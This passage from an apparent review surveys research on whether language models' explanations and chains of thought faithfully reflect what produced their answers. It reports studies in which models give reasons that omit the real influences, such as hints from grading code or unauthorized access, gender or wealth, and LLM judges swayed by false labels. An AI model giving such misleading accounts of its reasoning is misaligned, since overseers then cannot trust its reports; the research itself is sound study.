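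The gap between the probe and the reader was large on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap is the difference in how fast their accuracy rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The answer was also readable earlier in larger models, probably because they could produce more of the answers without reasoning.

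Remarks in which the model appeared to change its mind, such as "wait, that can't be right", occurred almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, so they were rarely performative. But results were mixed on whether the remark and the shift came at the same point in a response.

### Why an early answer does not make the later text unfaithful

One of the anachronism questions concerns a man who speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima in 1945. A model may detect the mismatch as soon as it has read the sentence, and a probe may already be able to read "yes" from its activations. If the model then writes that iPhones did not exist in 1945, that explanation comes after the decision but still gives the reason for it. The probe may be detecting something close to that reason. When Cox and colleagues translated v into words for the anachronism task, they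 found terms such as "impossible", which suggests that v represents a general concept rather than a stored "yes".

The earlier definition of faithfulness also requires only that an explanation accurately reflect the process behind the answer, which it can do whether the model writes it before, during or after that process. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) are more careful than some later work, writing that when reasoning does not change the answer, there is "no strong reason to believe" that it is faithful. This removes a reason to trust the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be accurate.

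Later text can matter even when it does not change the answer, just as a check can matter when it finds no error. On anachronisms, removing the reasoning rarely changed an answer, but reasoning that supported the opposite answer changed most of them. The answers therefore still depended on the content of the reasoning, and the models kept their first answers partly because their own reasoning did not contradict them.

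Some researchers would go further and drop the requirement that the answer depend only on the written reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, another LessWrong post, credits the blogger nostalgebraist with the point that such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It may not even be desirable, since if a model can already answer correctly but makes an error in its reasoning, most users would want the correct answer rather than the one the error implies. Lanham and colleagues note that a model might also use the extra tokens for computation that the words do not describe. The answer would then depend on the text even though the text misreports how the model reached it.

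Writing the explanation first keeps the answer label out of the context, but it helps less if the model already favors an answer before it starts explaining, as it may. On easy questions, the model has usually nearly decided by then. The written reasoning has more influence on hard questions, where a one-sided defense of a wrong answer would do the most damage.

### The two orders compared

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining before or after answering changes a model's answers to questions about images. They gave two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the same instructions each time and changed only whether the reply began with the answer or with a short explanation. The table shows selected results before any further training. Agreement is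 the share of items on which both orders led to the same answer.

| Test | Qwen: explanation first | Qwen: answer first | Qwen: agreement | LLaVA: explanation first | LLaVA: answer first | LLaVA: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge, easy questions (accuracy) | 86.2% | 87.8% | 91.5% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| Everyday knowledge, 70 hard questions (accuracy) | 80.0% | 75.7% | 82.2% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
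| Statements that contradict an image (F1) | 79.2% | 52.1% | 58.1% | 62.4% | 75.6% | 63.5% |

Explaining first made Qwen much better at recognizing contradictions and made LLaVA worse at it. Qwen's scores in the two orders differed by about a point at most on statements that an image confirmed or left open. On the hard questions, the two orders differed by three answers for Qwen and seven for LLaVA, too few to support a conclusion.

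In a fourth test, models match two similar images with two similar captions. Qwen's average accuracy across the four subtasks was nearly the same whether it explained first (71%) or answered first (72%), because large changes on individual subtasks mostly offset each other. When it answered first, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 42.5% on one subtask and rose from 55.5% to 82.5% on another.

If a model uses its explanation to reach an answer, writing the explanation first should sometimes change the answer. Liang and colleagues therefore seem mistaken to interpret getting the same answer in either order as a sign of faithfulness. They argue that the order should not matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Agreement can also have a trivial cause. When LLaVA had to choose an image for a caption, it picked the first image almost every time, so its answers in the two orders agreed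 on more than 94% of items. Its accuracy was about 95% when the first image was correct and 0.8% when the second one was.

One question from the everyday knowledge test asks what some orange vehicles at an airport are for. The gold label is "air traffic". When LLaVA answered first, it chose "air traffic" and explained that the vehicles were air traffic controllers. When it explained first, it wrote that they were likely shuttles or trucks and then chose "shuttle". The answer matched the explanation both times, and the model was wrong only when it explained first.

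The researchers then trained both models on explanations that argued for the gold label, with the explanation placed either before or after the answer. Agreement rose on most tasks, and on the test that includes contradictions, both models now scored slightly higher in every category when the answer came first. Even after training, explanations did not always match answers. LLaVA, for example, now chose "air traffic" and then explained that the orange vehicles were passenger shuttles.

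Before training, Qwen broke the required format more often when it explained first, for instance by declining every option or describing the image instead of choosing. A program that expects one of the options would count such a reply as wrong, so some of the explanation-first scores may understate the model's ability.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A model asked to explain before answering can still write whatever suits the answer it is likely to give. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes language models that judge other models' work commit to specific evidence first. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, supporting each note with a quotation, and must not give a verdict. It cannot change the notes afterwards. It then scores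 both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals decide the verdict.

They compared this with a judge that gives a verdict and then a brief explanation, and with one that must reason through the same four criteria without committing to quotations. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters served as judges. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

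The researchers then added labels that claimed to say whether a language model or an older extraction method had produced each summary. In the false-label condition they swapped these labels. In a further condition they revealed the supposedly true labels after the judge had seen the false ones, and let it reconsider. The ranges cover the five judges:

| Procedure | Ties, no labels | Ties, false labels | Chose summary 1, no labels | Chose summary 1, false labels | Changed the verdict after the correction |
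|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 0% | 0% | 46–55% | 75–100% | 76–85% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 7–21% | 10–21% | 65–90% | 76–82% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | 82–92% | 3–9% | 4–9% | 5–22% |

False labels strongly affected the first two procedures and hardly affected the third. It is less clear what the judges were responding to. The main text of *Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that the verdict-first judges barely moved toward the summary the false labels favored, but one part of the appendix describes them as moving away from it and another as favoring it. Summary 1 also gained when the labels were supposedly true, which would be strange if the judges simply preferred one label.

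For the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues considered only cases in which the labels left the verdict unchanged. They turned the explanation written with labels and the one written without them into vectors, x and y, and calculated the distance between them:

δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

A distance of 0 means that the vectors point the same way, and 1 means that they point in opposite directions. When the verdict and the summaries are the same, a large distance suggests that the reasons depend on something other than the evidence. The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge. These figures are hard to believe if taken literally, because unrelated vectors have a distance of 0.5, so 0.75 would mean that two explanations of one verdict about one pair of summaries were close to opposites. Rewording an explanation would also increase the distance, even if the reasons stayed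 the same.

A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is how often the explanation's language was closer to a description of the favored label than to a description of the other one, again with the verdict unchanged. The share was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most about 10% for the other three judges. Some judges therefore adapted their reasons to a label even when it did not change their verdict. A meaningless badge influenced the susceptible judges about as much as the labels did.

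Tapwal and colleagues report the distance separately for each procedure only in two other tests, where they padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations moved by 0.08 to 0.11 under the evidence-first procedure, 0.13 to 0.18 under verdict-first and 0.22 to 0.28 under criteria-first. Reasoning through criteria before deciding thus made the explanations less stable than giving the verdict first, possibly because criteria such as completeness and fluency give a judge more ways to praise padding or confidence. The published criteria-first prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation in the required reply, so the judges may not have written their reasoning first.

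The evidence-first results also have a simpler explanation. If a judge calls nearly everything a tie, labels, padding and tone will rarely change its verdict, and its explanations are unlikely to change much either. Ties were usually correct for these pairs, but the experiment cannot show whether the procedure would protect a judge that had to choose between summaries of different quality. Tapwal and colleagues also compared language-model summaries with much weaker ones, but they do not break those results down by procedure. They also give no confidence intervals.

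Even if the model commits to quotations early, it may already have settled on an answer. The labels are in the prompt while the judge writes its notes, so it could select quotations that favor one summary and then score them honestly. Hiding the labels until the notes are final would keep them from influencing the selection. In the film review, the misleading cue comes from the text itself, so the equivalent would be to require quotations for both labels before the model chooses one. The context would then include both the thin plot and the reviewer's fascination.

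## Testing whether an explanation says more than the answer does

One way to check an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the model's answers. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its answers. If an explanation contains information about how the model decides, the observer should predict better after reading it. But the observer may also predict better simply because the explanation gives the answer away.

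### Reading the answer off the explanation

Researchers used to grade explanations mainly by their similarity to ones that people had written. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method can give a higher score to an explanation that contradicts the model's answer. If the gold label is A and the model answers B, an explanation that supports A will look more like the human one than one that supports B.

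They measured simulatability instead. The observer guesses the model's prediction ŷ from the input x alone, then guesses again from x and the explanation e. The gain from one explanation is:

gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

Each term is 1 if the observer guesses correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. The gain is therefore 1, 0 or −1.

An explanation can give away the model's answer, a problem called label leakage. Suppose a model explains its classification of a film review by writing, "This is a negative review because the reviewer criticizes the plot." An observer can name the model's answer without reading the review. The observer's predictions will be nearly perfect, but they will have learned nothing about how the model decides.

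Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations for a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of those for sentence pairs leak the answer. One person justified the label "neutral" by writing, "You can not infer they are at church," where "can not infer" is enough to identify the label. The researchers do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually makes its conclusion clear. They wanted to know whether the rest of the explanation helps.

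Their method sorts explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking (k = 1) if the observer can name ŷ from the explanation alone, and as non-leaking (k = 0) if not. They average the gain within each group and then give both groups equal weight:

LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ_(i in group k) (1[ŷ_i | x_i, e_i] − 1[ŷ_i | x_i])

LAS = ½ (LAS_0 + LAS_1)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability, and n_k is the number of explanations in group k. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 explanations, and 90 out of every 100 leak. The leaking explanations have an average gain of 0.28 and the others have an average gain of −0.05. Then:

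raw gain = 0.90 × 0.28 + 0.10 × (−0.05) = 0.247

LAS = ½ (0.28 − 0.05) = 0.115

The adjustment cuts the score by more than half, because the non-leaking explanations, a tenth of the total, now determine half of it. This weighting also makes the score unstable. In a test of only 100 explanations with the same proportions, one changed guess about a non-leaking explanation would move the score by 0.05, compared with less than 0.006 for a leaking one.

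### How stable and how strict the adjusted score is

Hase and colleagues applied the score to four systems built on the language model T5, with another copy of T5 as the observer. Two systems wrote explanations for a given label, and two wrote them from the question alone. The researchers repeated everything with two other random seeds, which set the starting point for training. The table gives results for commonsense questions, with the adjusted scores in percentage points.

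| Who wrote the explanation | Observer's accuracy with the explanation | Score, first seed | Score, second seed | Score, third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| One network that answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| One network that explains without seeing its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | −5.4 | −3.5 |
| A network that explains every option, before another chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
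| A network that explains from the question, before another answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The observer did best with explanations from the network that answered first, but their adjusted score was close to zero in two of the three runs. About 86% of them leaked, so fewer than 140 non-leaking explanations determined half of the score. On sentence pairs, where almost every explanation leaked, one score for the same type of system was 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 8.6.

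The score also depends on the choice of observer. When another model, RoBERTa, replaced T5, the score for human explanations of sentence pairs fell from 4.3 to −1.1. Three of the researchers also acted as observers for 600 items. T5 had classified 214 of these explanations as non-leaking, the group that matters most to the score, but the researchers could name the answer from 87 of the 214.

The adjustment is also less strict than it appears. Explanations in the leaking group still give the answer away, so the gain in that group mostly reflects how hard the answer was to guess from the input. When there are only two labels, an observer that reads an explanation and fails to name "negative" must have named "positive". The non-leaking group then consists of explanations that point to the wrong label and vague ones that led to an unlucky guess, so a low score there is unsurprising.

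An explanation can also score highly when its writer doesn't know what produced the answer. The human explanations scored highest in the table, but the people who wrote them were justifying gold labels that Rajani and colleagues had supplied. Leakage-adjusted simulatability measures whether an explanation connects the input to the answer, and a good rationalisation does this too.

### Predicting the gold label instead

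Wiegreffe and colleagues changed what the observer had to predict. They were adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the input to see whether its answers and explanations broke down together. With enough noise, the model produced text such as "a hamburger is a hamburger" and often no usable answer, so an observer had nothing to predict. They therefore used the gold label y:

quality = Acc(y | x, e) − Acc(y | x)

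Acc is the observer's accuracy. This small change can reverse the result. Model A's explanations always support its own prediction, and model B's always support the gold label. Each model classifies 70 of 100 film reviews correctly. Suppose an observer given only the reviews correctly guesses 80 of the model's predictions and 80 of the gold labels. When the observer also sees an explanation, it chooses whichever label the explanation supports.

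| Model | Gain when the observer predicts the model's answer | Gain when the observer predicts the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +20 points | −10 points |
| Model B | −10 points | +20 points |

When the target is the gold label, a model scores well by arguing for the correct answer, even if its own answer was wrong, and loses points for accurately explaining its own mistake. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure rationale quality, not simulatability. They note that a low score can mean either that the explanations are poor or that the model often gives wrong answers and explains them consistently.

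Their results fit the second possibility. The table shows quality, in percentage points, for a version of T5 that generates its answer and then its explanation.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Quality of human explanations | Quality of the model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 90.8% | 7.8 | −0.9 |
| Commonsense questions, three options | 64.8% | 21.3 | −6.2 |
| Commonsense questions, five options | 55.6% | 19.1 | −6.1 |

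The model's explanations made the observer worse at finding the correct answer, and the effect was larger on datasets where the model made more mistakes. We would expect this if explanations follow the model's answer, but the explanations may also have been worse on the harder questions, and these averages cannot separate the two causes.

### Predicting answers to new inputs

A newer test asks the observer to predict how the model will answer a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the original input with something changed. The observer sees both inputs and the model's answer to the original, and makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Because the observer knows the original answer both times, an explanation that merely repeats that answer adds no information.

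Suppose a model answers "negative" to the film review and cites the thin plot. A researcher replaces "thin" with "clever" and changes nothing else. An observer who believes the explanation will expect the answer to change to "positive". If the model actually based its answer on the word "but", it will still answer "negative", and the explanation will have misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues used this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They built 7,000 pairs of original and counterfactual questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model reads a short profile and predicts something about the person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a job. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

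Earlier tests often created counterfactual inputs by inserting a random word or editing one feature, which can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. For the six datasets of profiles, Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features. Five language models served as observers, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. They then calculated the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

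NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

The numerator is the improvement from the explanations, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For example, observers correctly predicted 70.4% of Gemma 3 4B's answers without its explanations and 81.2% with them. The gain is 10.8 out of a possible 29.6 points, or 36.5%. This was the highest result, and the lowest was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen model.

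The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted the wrong answer even after reading the explanation.

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanations | Observers' accuracy with explanations | NSG | Every observer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
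| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The explanations helped even though the models were often wrong, with average accuracy ranging from 39% to 68% on the six datasets with gold labels. A wrong answer does not count against an explanation here, because the observer predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one.

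Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit a barrier, which would kill the four men inside, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that a car should generally stay on its path and not swerve into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the genders. All the observers expected GPT-5.2 to choose the barrier again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after giving a similar explanation.

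The principle about swerving supports the first choice well, and a reader who saw only that choice would have no reason to doubt it. Other cases in this column may be less clear. The count includes some in which the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation, and some in which the model's second answer may have been partly random.

The NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across the models for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from one Gemma model made predictions much worse, with an NSG of −30.4%. A model's average across subjects is therefore a poor guide to how much its explanations improve predictions on a particular kind of question.

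The test also cannot credit a model for reporting a near tie. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.55 and the decoder samples, an observer who knows this exact probability will still predict the answer correctly only 55% of the time. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen "arbitrarily" because the two outcomes were equally bad. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to ask the question repeatedly to check this.

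### Observers who repeat the first answer

An observer can do fairly well on counterfactual inputs by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer. Suppose the model repeats its first answer on 70 of 100 counterfactual inputs. An observer who always predicts that answer scores 70% without understanding anything. If another observer scores 65% by thinking about each case, an explanation could raise this to 70% just by persuading the observer that the first answer was good. The NSG would be 14%, higher than the lowest result Mayne and colleagues found.

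Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, set out to measure this habit. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and collected an explanation of each answer. Observers then predicted the model's answer to a variation of the question. Some variations replaced a word with a near synonym, changed "all" to "some" or added background facts. With a_i for the model's first answer and p_i for the observer's prediction of its next one, the rate of repetition over N predictions is:

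repetition = (1/N) Σ_i 1[p_i = a_i]

Hong and Roth also calculate this rate for only the questions the model first got wrong, where they consider repetition clearly undesirable. This brings the gold label back into a test that is supposed to be about the model. If a model wrongly believes that Aristotle used a laptop, it may well make the same mistake when the wording changes, and an observer would be right to expect that. A better measure would count repetitions only when the model changed its answer.

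Explanations improved predictions in these experiments. On average, explanations written after the answer raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model observer by 31.5 percentage points and that of a stronger one by 15.6. For chains of thought, the increases were 30.2 and 14.9 points. The stronger observer improved less because it was already more accurate without explanations. People also predicted more accurately with explanations. They read about a "robot's" answers and were told to predict its next answer, not to give their own.

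The observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting the model to change its answer when it did not. Depending on the observer, this error occurred in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the answer stayed the same when no explanation was given, and in 12% to 20% when one was. An explanation could reduce these errors by showing that the changed feature was unimportant to the model, or by arguing for the first answer so convincingly that the observer kept predicting it. In the second case, any good argument for that answer would have the same effect.

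Leakage can also return in a different form. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by Hong and Roth, tested three open models on questions about short passages, using another question about the same passage as the counterfactual. Explanations written after the answer increased the share of exactly correct predictions by only 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while chains of thought increased it by 18.4 to 24.0.

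One of the paper's examples suggests why the difference was so large. The second question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The chain of thought had stated that the passage does not mention this office, only an Office of Western Medicine. The observer changed its prediction to "no answer", which matched the model's answer. It could have taken this from the chain of thought without learning how the model decides. Long reasoning about a passage is more likely to contain such facts than a short justification.

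Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations helped observers more than their chains of thought did. In their tests, the new question was about a different patient or employee, so the chain of thought was less likely to contain its answer. The chains of thought were also about five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

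### Explanations written by other models

Both problems raise Wang's question of whether an outside narrator's explanation of the same answer would have helped as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The observer still had to predict the original model's next answer.

In one example, the replacement failed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed her profile so that she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still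 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

The averages show a much smaller difference. The table covers the three largest or most capable models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
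|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

(Some differences do not match the rounded figures beside them exactly.)

A model's own explanations were more helpful in every family, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Leakage and repetition cannot easily explain the difference either, since both explanations supported the same answer. A model's explanations therefore contain some information specific to that model.

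But other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Most of the gain came from material that another model could also supply, such as general knowledge about heart disease or a persuasive case for the first answer. Observers were right about 72% of the time without explanations, so a model's own explanations improved accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over another model's. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a larger difference for chains of thought. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

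The other models in the comparison were also explaining their own decisions, which they had reached independently, rather than imitating the original model. A harder test would use a model that is given the original model's answer, and perhaps many of its earlier answers, and has to infer what influences them. Such a model might close a gap of one percentage point.

The advantage could also come from a private chain of thought, which a reasoning model can use when it explains its answer. This seems unlikely to be the whole cause, because the Gemma models do not write one and still had an advantage. In a separate comparison with reasoning turned off, the advantage was 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 points for GPT-5.2.

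The effect of the order of the answer and explanation is harder to rule out. Mayne and colleagues randomly asked for the answer first in some prompts and last in others, and their results combine both orders. Explanations that came first may have influenced the answers, which could account for part of the advantage. Comparing only the answer-first prompts would better test whether explanations that follow an answer also reflect what produced it.

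Even that comparison could give a high score to an explanation that is wrong about the answer it explains, because the observer predicts the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose a model usually gives a lot of weight to a film's plot, but this time the word "but" led it to answer "negative". It explains its answer by citing the thin plot. An observer who reads this will correctly expect the model to judge other films with thin plots negatively. The explanation will score well because it accurately describes how the model usually judges films, even though it gives the wrong reason for this particular answer.

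## Testing whether an explanation names what produced the answer

An explanation can help observers predict a model's other answers even if it gives the wrong reason for the answer it explains. To test the stated reason, a researcher changes one factor in the input, measures how much the answer changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions that factor.

An explanation can fail by omitting a factor that changed the answer or by crediting one that made no difference. A test that checks only whether explanations mention the influential factors will miss the second failure, and a model could pass such a test by mentioning everything in the prompt.

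### Planted cues

One of the first studies of this kind was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They added cues to prompts, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was (A). The cues pushed models toward particular answers, but the models' chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30% of the time. If gender had made no difference, GPT-3.5 would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

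None of the explanations mentioned gender. In one, GPT-3.5 justified choosing the younger woman by citing her problem-solving skills. When the older candidate was the woman, it chose her and cited her age and experience. Each explanation fits its answer, and only comparing the two reveals the influence of gender, which both omit.

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, ran a similar test on explanations written after the answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice exam question, then asked the same question in a new conversation with a hint pointing to another option. If the model switched to that option, they asked for its reasons. A second language model judged whether the explanation both mentioned the hint and relied on it. The table gives the share of explanations that did both.

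| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer by unauthorized access | 8.6% | 14.1% | 26% | 54% |
| The answer appears in markup around the question | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| A Stanford professor gives the answer | 36.1% | 66.3% | 54% | 68% |
| The answer appears in grading code | 2.8% | 14.4% | 14% | 4% |

The figures for the two open models are each based on 1,000 changed answers, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini on only 50. All four models mentioned the professor more often than any other source. In a separate experiment, Llama credited a professor in 21.2% of cases and a taxi driver in 2.3%, although both had changed its answer. Models may be more likely to report an influence when it also sounds like a good reason.

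These are older models, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, along with a user's suggested answer. Each reply had to end with a line naming any supplied information the model had relied on, or "none".

To decide whether a suggestion had mattered, Zhou and colleagues asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer and gave it at most once in those four attempts. If the model gave that answer at least three times, or had not adopted it in the first place, they counted the suggestion as non-influential. They left out the cases in between. Their main score is balanced accuracy:

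balanced accuracy = ½ [P(credits the suggestion | influential) + P(does not credit it | non-influential)]

A model that always or never credits the suggestion has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy was 0.53. The highest score was 0.66, and GPT-5.5 came close to it by crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

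Asking each question several times makes the measurement more reliable, but it remains unreliable when the model is almost evenly split between two answers. Suppose a user suggests "negative" for the film review and the model agrees, though it would have given that answer 55% of the time without the suggestion. By chance alone, the test with four repeats would classify the suggestion as influential 24% of the time, classify it as non-influential 39% of the time, and leave it out 37% of the time.

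### Comparing every part of the question

Planting cues tests only the influences researchers thought to plant. Matton and colleagues instead examine all the main parts, or "concepts", of an ordinary question. In the nursing question, these include the candidates' ages, genders and skills.

First, a language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one concept in each version. The model under test then answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times. For a concept C in question x, with x′ as a version in which C has changed, its causal effect is:

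CE(C) = average over x′ of D_KL(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x))

P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers then calculate the explanation-implied effect, EE(C), the share of explanations, across the original and rewritten questions, in which the model presents C as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question.

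Each question has only a few concepts, so a correlation computed from one question alone is very uncertain. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that pools information across questions, assuming that concepts of the same type have effects of similar size.

One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man who signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with the measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven temperature. The question is which man is "generally incompetent", and one option is that the answer is undetermined.

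| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models almost always chose "undetermined". GPT-4o always mentioned what the men were doing, which barely affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected its answer most. The plain correlation between GPT-4o's three pairs of figures is about −0.50, or −0.34 with pooling.

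GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o declined to choose between the men and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The actions were just as ambiguous in that version, so ambiguity alone cannot explain why the models had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judging people by their social group. The explanations gave a reasonable defense of a cautious answer but left out what had made the models cautious.

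GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it almost never mentioned wealth, because it correctly emphasized the concept with the largest effect. Claude's answer hardly depended on any of the three concepts, so its score of 0.45 is a correlation with effects close to zero, and its 90% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00. Across 30 questions on social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models.

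The scores were lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.30 to 0.50. In one question, a 19-year-old had collapsed during cheerleading practice and refused food in the hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment. Claude never mentioned it, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

Changing one concept at a time can also miss an influence. Suppose a film reviewer complains about a thin plot and poor acting, and either complaint alone would make the model answer "negative". Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have an effect. An accurate explanation that cites both would then look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that related concepts cause problems and suggest changing several at once.

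### The reason a model names and the reason that predicts its choices

A researcher can also infer what matters to a model from a long series of its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, and tested each model with reasoning turned on and off. Every option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. The model named its choice and then the attribute it said mattered most, as in "A. Safety."

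Freedman and Toni used part of the data to fit a logistic regression that predicts each model's choices:

log [p_A / (1 − p_A)] = β_0 + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here p_A is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how many levels better A is on attribute f, and β_f is the attribute's weight, inferred from the model's past choices. Each attribute contributes β_f d_f. Suppose A is one level better on efficacy (weight 1.2), one level worse on safety (0.9) and two levels better on durability (0.3). The contributions are 1.2, −0.9 and 0.6. If β_0 is 0 and the drugs are equal on adherence, the total of 0.9 gives A a probability of 0.71. Efficacy contributed most, so it is the inferred driver, and a model that answered "A. Durability." would have named the wrong attribute.

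On new problems, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices, and the model named the inferred driver in 61.0%. The second figure probably understates the explanations' accuracy, because Freedman and Toni identified the driver from the choice that the regression predicted. When the prediction was wrong, the driver favored the option that the model had rejected, so a model giving a reason for its actual choice could not name it. Agreement could therefore hardly exceed 80%. If nearly all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, models named the driver in about three-quarters of those cases.

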